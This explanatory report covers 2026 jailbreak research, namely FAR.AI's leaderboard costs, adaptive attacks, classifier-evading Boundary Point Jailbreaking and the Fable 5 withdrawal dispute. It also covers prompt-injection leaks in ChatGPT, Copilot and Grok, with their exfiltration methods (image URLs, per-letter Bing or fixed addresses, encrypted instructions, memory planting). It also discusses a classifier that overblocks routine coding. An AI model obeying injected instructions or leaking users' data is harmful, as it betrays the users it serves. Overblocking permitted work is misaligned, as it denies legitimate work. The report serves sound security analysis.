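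The weakest domain can differ between the two measures. FAR.AI's blog post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24 for hacking on Grok 4.5, but by the estimate for a first find, hacking was the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The post also says the $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, although the technical report records no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

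These figures cover only the charges for using the models and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating the cost of an attack, because the ranking stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, while the amounts changed considerably.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there was no find from which to calculate a cost, but a search that finds nothing still gives some information. If a share $p$ of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none is

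$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of combinations are universal, and that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues use this kind of limit to get their minimum of $14,200.

The $14,200 figure is a minimum for the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. It also applies only to someone who combines these 67 techniques at random, and someone with a new technique might succeed immediately. But there may be no universal jailbreak among the combinations, in which case an attacker using this method would fail however much they spent. The technical report gives the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how far either exceeds the minimum.

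FAR.AI advertises a gap of more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models, based on comparing the $14,200 minimum cost of a first find with the $58 average cost of many. Using first-find estimates for both, the gap is still large, at least 69 to 139 times for Grok 4.5 and 24 to 46 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain.

FAR.AI says in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that the two strongest models "did not fail once", but this is true only of universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one hacking request that came without any jailbreak. It is also unclear how often the automated judges miss harmful answers from the strongest models. People checked 200 answers from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks, so the check could not measure how often the judges miss them.

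### Which layer stopped the requests

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each company's interface rejected a harmful request without a jailbreak before the model began to answer. The table shows the rates for the technical requests.

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Hacking | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
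| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 19.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four companies blocked most requests at the interface, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak on Grok or Gemini. That suggests their makers could protect the other domains too if they extended their filters. (Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026, shortly before the test.)

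A model can also resist attacks without a strong filter at its interface. OpenAI's interface let through nearly all the chemical requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still yielded no universal jailbreak in that domain, so the model's own refusals or a later check must have stopped the attacks. A partial filter doesn't help much against well-disguised requests. Grok's interface rejected 39% of plain chemical requests, yet a first jailbreak of Grok cost least in chemistry. Any attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of requests has evidently got past such a filter.

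FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed minimum standard for the industry. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably produces practical help with weapons or hacking. The standard requires only defences that other companies have already described publicly and put into use. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

Governments could require the models they buy to pass, although passing would not make a model secure. They have few other measures to rely on, at least in biology. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. A future standard would also need to limit how many harmless requests a provider may block. Otherwise, companies could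 meet it by refusing to discuss whole subjects.

### Attackers who adapt to each refusal

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be the most effective against well-defended models, but each needs its own search against the live system, which would have cost too much across so many requests.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with jailbreak prompts written by an open model whose refusals had been removed. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The 7,826 requests covered ten subjects, including hacking, physical harm, misinformation and medical advice.

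| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises, which resemble many of FAR.AI's techniques, almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Adaptive search did far better, and usually succeeded within one or two rounds of rewriting. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result for Fable 5, because a 5% success rate across thousands of requests is far from a universal jailbreak, and many of the requests were about subjects other than weapons and hacking, which Anthropic guards most heavily.

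Franco's results also show the effect of layered defenses. In the adaptive search, Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among the attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded roughly 10% of the time on both models. Fable 5's advantage against this attack therefore came mostly from the attempts that got no reply, probably because a filter stopped them. Against persuasion, Fable 5 did better even on the attempts it answered.

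The newest of the three models did worst, but Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

Human experts adapt as well. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that his team at AISI had found a jailbreak for every model it had tested. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, and Davies used the time needed to find one as a rough measure of a model's resistance. The team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

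Times also varied by subject within a single model. The team took around five hours to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Across different companies' newest models, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The team were specialists with two years of practice, so most attackers would need longer.

The written summary of the talk describes open models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies didn't give that number in the talk and said only that there had been much less progress where attackers can alter the weights, so it is unclear what the figure measures. FAR.AI's own work also suggests that open models are easier to break. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% for low-skill attackers on the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

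Davies also used data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan to test whether more capable models resist attacks better. He compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (the summary gives an R² of 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training.

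This seems to conflict with the curve that Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues fitted, in which attacks succeed less often as the target becomes more capable. But their attackers were other models, which a capable target could outmatch. The competition used human attackers, who may lose less of their advantage when the target improves.

Closed chatbots also gave in to persistence in a US government test. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get attack plans from the versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available to the public in spring 2026. All four refused at first but produced a plan in under 12 hours. The office did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. Getting one plan is also much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and the versions tested were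 older than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak is of little use if it leaves the model unable to give useful answers. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Filters could increase it indirectly by forcing attackers to disguise their requests in elaborate ways that the model then has to decode.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, and compared the scores with those for the same questions asked plainly. If $A_0$ is the plain score and $A$ the score under a jailbreak, the tax is

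$$\frac{A_0-A}{A_0}.$$

For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and stronger models can read ciphers that weaker ones cannot, so stronger models are more useful to an attacker who breaks them.

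Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack that AISI researchers helped develop, avoided the trade-off almost entirely. It automatically searches for text that misleads the classifier when placed before a question, while leaving the question itself readable. On the three Claude models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of exchanges on 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. The evasion rate doesn't show how often the models gave harmful help. The search also needs repeated access to the live classifier, so account bans could stop an outsider.

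Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on those that need only knowledge. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, the average loss was 40%. The small loss on multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much a jailbreak disrupts complex tasks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. The finding also matters for the leaderboard, because FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

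The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed rating jailbreaks chiefly by the capability they unlock. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the draft, which covers hacking and is open for comment until December 21, 2026. A jailbreak scores zero for capability if it offers nothing beyond what existing tools and models provide, so breaking a closed model counts as less serious once an open model can do the same work.

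### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since the July test. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets forbidden help from later models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%, so Google's model is still easier to break. These rates are low, but the tracker also found that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

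Grok's record is less consistent. FAR.AI's hand-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. On the security index of F5 Labs (2026), Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July, when the best model scored 93.08. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 High third with 93.31, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The new score suggests that a company can close much of the gap within months, but the index measures resistance to common attacks and doesn't count universal jailbreaks, so Grok 4.7 might still fail FAR.AI's test.

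## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all users, three days after releasing it. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic added a classifier and restored the service on July 1. Nobody can withdraw and repair an open model like this. But in Anthropic's own tests, the open model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that had led to the order.

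### From release to return

Anthropic released the model in two versions on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Both versions use the same underlying model, so someone who got past all of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

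Within days, the government learned that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had raised the alarm and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. Amazon did not confirm this.

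Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

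This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to identify foreign nationals.

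Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations on June 26. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model to its own services the next day. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms was to follow as quickly as possible.

### The disputed bypass

In its statement of June 12, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws the model found were few, minor and already known. The statement did not mention the code that showed how to exploit one of them, but Anthropic described that code on June 30. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this kind, no frontier company could release anything new.

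David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks argued that any bypass giving people the use of a cyberweapon is serious. He was relaying what he had heard in conversations inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

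Anthropic openly objected to withdrawing the model, which fits part of what Sacks wrote. It is harder to establish whether Amodei also refused to fix the bypass. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix it in its statements of June 12 and June 30. CNAS writes that the company did not "immediately" fix the bypass and disable access, which could mean that Anthropic refused or that the fix took longer than the government was willing to wait.

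Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, denied that there had been a jailbreak. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that she described Amazon's findings as prompts for defensive work that security teams need. Unlike most people who commented, she had read the findings, but it was Anthropic that had shown them to her.

Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A prompt that gets one of these requests answered is a jailbreak in the usual sense, because it defeats a safeguard, but the attacker may gain nothing dangerous. Anthropic puts the Amazon bypass in this group and calls such jailbreaks minor. More serious ones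 unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and the most serious are universal.

The exploit demonstration is harder to class as minor. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The list puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", meaning work that security professionals do every day but that Fable 5 should refuse until Anthropic can tell who is asking. By that list, at least one of Amazon's results appears to be something the classifiers should have blocked.

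Anthropic responds that the results gave attackers nothing new. It gave other models the same tasks and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic lists eight models for the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but acknowledges very limited knowledge of the specifics.

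This check is good evidence of what Amazon demonstrated, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from the result. It is weaker evidence of what the same technique could have produced on other code. If the researchers tried the technique only on software with simple flaws, it could have found only simple flaws, whichever model they used. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but *Redeploying Fable 5* reports no trial of it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Sacks was worried that the safeguards could be bypassed, and Anthropic responded by describing what the bypass had produced.

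Britain's AISI had also made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Within hours it developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations, and within days it extended this to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. CNAS takes this account from the model card Anthropic published with the release. Anthropic maintained on June 12 and again on June 30 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found none either when they tested the repaired model for FAR.AI in July. In April, AISI had needed only six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, which the June order did not cover.

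The researcher known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, using methods that included disguising requests with unusual characters and fictional stories. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) treats the claim as alleged. On June 12, Anthropic wrote that everything disclosed to it so far was either harmless or a minor finding that gave no help specific to Mythos. On June 30, it again classed all reported jailbreaks as minor. Neither statement names Pliny, so it is unclear whether Anthropic examined the claim.

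The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which might let the group copy its abilities. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion contributed to the order, the severity of Amazon's finding does not fully explain the government's response, and repairing Fable 5's classifiers would not have addressed that concern.

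### The added classifier

While the model was offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the technique gets through, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic has published no rate for variations on it. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not claim that.

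When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeats Amazon's method may therefore still get an answer about the same flaws, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of keeping people away from abilities that only the stronger model has, but it also means the repair did little to keep these flaws hidden.

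The new classifier stops more harmless work as well, especially routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how much more, but even a small error rate can affect many people when attacks are rare. Suppose that one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of everything else. For each attack it catches, it stops about

$$\frac{9{,}999\times 0.01}{0.99}\approx 101$$

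harmless requests. These rates are invented for illustration, apart from the 99%.

When the classifier raises a false alarm, Opus 4.8 still answers, so users lose less than they would from a refusal, but they get an older, weaker model than the one they pay for. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks while preparing its article on this subject. The classifier flagged the question, and it went to Opus 4.8. Security workers had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

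Defenders have to find vulnerabilities in order to fix them, so Anthropic wants to block only searches that find flaws other widely available models would miss. A classifier cannot easily judge this from the request, because the same words may lead to a trivial flaw in one program and a serious one in another. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a stronger model, so work that Fable 5 should refuse in June may be acceptable by December.

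### A scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates jailbreaks that concern hacking from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

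Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. If the first, capability gain, scores zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and they skip the other three. Otherwise they add up the scores, and the total gives a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair is possible, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another known weakness.

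The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The ratings in the last column are the writer's interpretation of the draft, not Anthropic's or Amazon's.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes even experts well beyond existing tools | Zero, because other public models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, because it found several flaws; its full range is unknown |
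| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little skill or effort to turn it into a working attack | Fairly high, because it took little skill at prompting |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, because the press has described it |

On this reading the finding is CJS-0 because it scores zero on capability gain, although the other three criteria score above zero. If someone showed that the same technique made Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model could, the other three scores would count too, and the finding could fall in one of the upper bands.

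The examples published with the draft work the same way. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0. Other examples concern Log4Shell, a flaw revealed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to this flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same behaviour today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

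Resilient Cyber welcomes the scale but objects that it leaves out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak does far more damage on a model that controls a company's servers than on one that answers customers' questions. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, has a similar gap because it ignores whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS for that reason. CNAS proposes four criteria, including one that Anthropic's draft lacks: whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single message, into longer conversations and then into long tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

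It also matters who scores a jailbreak's severity. In June Anthropic measured the capability gain from a jailbreak of its own product, and the result supported its case for putting the product back on sale. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and tests unreleased models for several companies, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to his organisation's findings but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetable for repairs and give no guarantee of acting. Resilient Cyber wants an independent standards body to run the severity scale. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. That would have given the government its own version of Anthropic's check, possibly before it issued the order.

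In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a likely successor to the scale. It also has four criteria. Each is scored from zero to three, with two measuring how serious a jailbreak is and two measuring how likely people are to find and use it. Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that one was based on the other.

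Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet and plans to test it on different jailbreaks while it collects comments. The Forum also says that a score of zero means the company should handle the jailbreak through its normal policies and the usual ratings for software flaws, not that the jailbreak is harmless. If the reading above is right, Amazon's finding would have called for a routine repair with the model still running.

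### What withdrawing a closed model achieved

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users on the day it received a single letter. The repair was also centralised, because Anthropic changed the system on its own computers and no user could keep the old version. The company also stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut them down. It now invites outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne.

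The same control let the government cut off users who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Moussouris thought the order had harmed national defence because it took a useful tool from the people who protect systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, expected AI companies to keep more models to themselves and become warier of telling the government about weaknesses. According to Techzine, OpenAI soon chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6, apparently in response.

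The security benefit of the withdrawal is much less clear. The order named two Anthropic models and did not affect Kimi K2.7. Anyone who wanted to find the flaws described in Amazon's report could have used Kimi during the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, and can still run it today without a classifier. Even an order against Moonshot, Kimi's maker, could not have affected the copies that people had already downloaded.

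The shutdown could therefore only have denied attackers the abilities that Fable 5 has and Kimi lacks. Anthropic and Sacks agree that Fable 5 can do much more than Kimi, but no public evidence shows that Amazon's technique unlocked those extra abilities. A closed model's safeguards also keep such abilities from attackers only for a limited time. Tom's Hardware reported that by September the open model GLM-5.3 was close to an earlier Mythos model at building exploits.

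## Hidden instructions that made chatbots leak their users' data

The safeguards in the Fable 5 dispute protect other people from a chatbot's user, but in a prompt injection the user is the victim. In 2025 and 2026, security companies showed that instructions hidden in emails and web pages could make three closed products, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok, send their users' private data to outsiders.

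### The four links in a leak

This kind of leak can happen only if the chatbot reads text that a stranger can write, fails to distinguish that text from its user's instructions, has access to private information, and has some way to send information out.

Suppose a stranger sends an office worker an email with a hidden request for passwords. Later, the worker asks a chatbot to summarise the week's mail. The chatbot reads the email, follows the request, finds a password in another message and adds it to the end of a web address on the stranger's site. When any program opens that address, the site logs the password.

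Chat windows load images automatically, so the chatbot only has to include an image with that address in its answer, and the worker doesn't have to click anything. Roman Samoilenko demonstrated this on ChatGPT in April 2023, as Willison reported in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. His instructions reached the chatbot in text the user copied from a website and pasted into the chat.

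Developers can try to break the chain at any point, but this often makes the chatbot less useful. For example, they can keep outside text away from the chatbot, but then it can't use that text. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft has reportedly added such options to one version of Copilot, which may miss relevant mail when they are used. The second link is the hardest to break because, as David C explained, models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

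Developers can also keep private data from any model that reads outside text, or block that model from sending data out. A 2026 attack that made Grok send out users' chats failed on Google's Gemini because Gemini's tool for running Python code cannot reach outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026).

### Seven weaknesses in ChatGPT

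*HackedGPT* (November 2025), a report from the security software company Tenable, describes seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. Most of the research used the GPT-4o model. The weaknesses put at risk the user's chat history and ChatGPT's memories, which are facts it keeps from earlier conversations. Memory is on by default, and ChatGPT adds the memories to the system prompt of each new conversation.

OpenAI had tried to keep users' private data away from instructions hidden in web pages. ChatGPT opens pages through a second model, SearchGPT, which cannot see the user's memories or conversation. Injecting instructions into SearchGPT was easy, but it had no private data to reveal.

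This isolation failed because SearchGPT's answer is added to the conversation as ordinary text. The researchers' web page made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found those instructions in its own earlier reply and followed them.

| Weakness | What it gave an attacker |
|---|---|
| Comments on web pages | Instructions reach SearchGPT when the user asks for a summary of the page |
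| Search results | Instructions reach SearchGPT when the user asks a question that leads it to the attacker's site |
| Prepared links | One click opens ChatGPT and submits the attacker's text as the user's own message |
| Trusted Bing addresses | Links to an attacker's site pass OpenAI's safety check |
| Conversation injection | Instructions pass from SearchGPT to ChatGPT |
| A display bug | The user cannot see those instructions |
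| Memory injection | Instructions carry over into later conversations |

OpenAI checks links before ChatGPT displays them, but the check always accepted addresses at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search results link to other sites through fixed Bing addresses that nobody can add data to, so Tenable got Bing to list a test page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then leak a word by including the links for its letters in order.

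The researchers also got SearchGPT to make ChatGPT save a memory with instructions to leak data in every answer, so the leak continued in later conversations. In 2024, another researcher had already planted false memories that made ChatGPT's Mac app copy all later conversations to an outside server, as Schneier described in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*.

Tenable reported all the weaknesses to OpenAI and worked with it to fix some of them, but several could still be exploited on ChatGPT 5 when the report came out. The researchers combined the weaknesses into four complete attacks and showed three of them working on ChatGPT 5. They showed the memory attack, which causes a lasting leak, only on GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether it also worked on ChatGPT 5.

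### A repaired leak that came back

On June 18, 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI about a leak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that gathers information for long reports. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes how almost invisible text in an email made the tool take data from the user's Gmail inbox, add it to a web address and open that address. OpenAI fixed this in early August by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only in the exact form it received them.

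Radware soon got around the new rule with a revised attack called ZombieAgent. The attack supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the addresses in order, without altering any of them (Goodin, 2026, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*).

The rule failed because choosing between fixed addresses also conveys information. With $N$ addresses to choose from, each visit can convey $\log_2 N$ bits. For 26 letters, ten digits and a space, that is

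$$\log_2 37\approx 5.2$$

bits, or one character per visit. Even two addresses would be enough, because six visits allow $2^6=64$ combinations. Limiting the number of addresses would therefore only slow the leak. To stop it, OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT from contacting sites that the attacker could watch.

To address this, OpenAI's second fix stops ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the user supplied it or it appears in a well-known public index. But being indexed is weak evidence that a site is safe, since Tenable had already got its own test pages into Bing's index.

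ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that it could spread like a computer worm. ChatGPT's connections to other services made these attacks more dangerous. SecurityWeek lists Gmail, the software platform GitHub, the project tracker Jira and Microsoft Teams among those services.

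### The Copilot leaks

The best-known leak, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and Teams chats. Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the account by the Aim Security team that found the flaw.

An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with other material. The instructions then made Copilot put the most sensitive information it could see into the address of an image. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

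The attack got past each of Microsoft's defences against it. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed these because the email never mentioned AI and seemed to address a human reader. A filter that removes outside links did not catch links written in a less common way. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request.

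The same team, now at Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot on December 3, 2026, under the name ReLeak. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one disguised as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that in two of the leaks, Copilot put an address containing the data in an image link or a saved document, and Microsoft's own services then opened it. The third used Copilot's code-running tool, which Microsoft had meant to cut off from the network. The researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak.

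Between these two reports, the security company Varonis found a series of leaks that each needed one click. Varonis' own account, *CoSnitch* (2026), attributes the August 2026 leak to Copilot Personal. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) wrongly attributes it to Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise.

In that attack, clicking a genuine Microsoft link opened Copilot and ran the attacker's text as if the user had typed it, so the model could not tell the attacker's instructions from the user's. If the user had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, Copilot could search them and send out what it found. In one test, it retrieved an email containing a password. A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory when Copilot summarised the page. Those instructions stayed there until the user deleted them, even if the user changed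 their password.

The two earlier leaks also needed only one click. Reprompt, from January 2026, had Copilot do everything twice, which got past a safeguard that checked only the first request. It did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The other leak affected that product, and *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the exposed data.

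### Grok's unrepaired leak

The Grok attack described in Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) encrypted its instructions, so a filter scanning a web page for suspicious text would find only scrambled characters. Grok decrypted the instructions with its code tool and then treated them as trusted, because they now appeared as output from a program it had just run instead of text from an outside source.

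The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Grok then opened a web address that contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and every prompt in the conversation. It did not warn the user or ask for permission.

Adversa AI told xAI, Grok's maker, about the leak on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19. Adversa AI published its findings the next day, leaving out the text needed to repeat the attack.

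xAI had received similar warnings before. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that images in Grok's answers could leak user data, in Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. xAI closed all his reports as "Informational", as Willison noted in a post of the same name.

### Demonstrations and actual thefts

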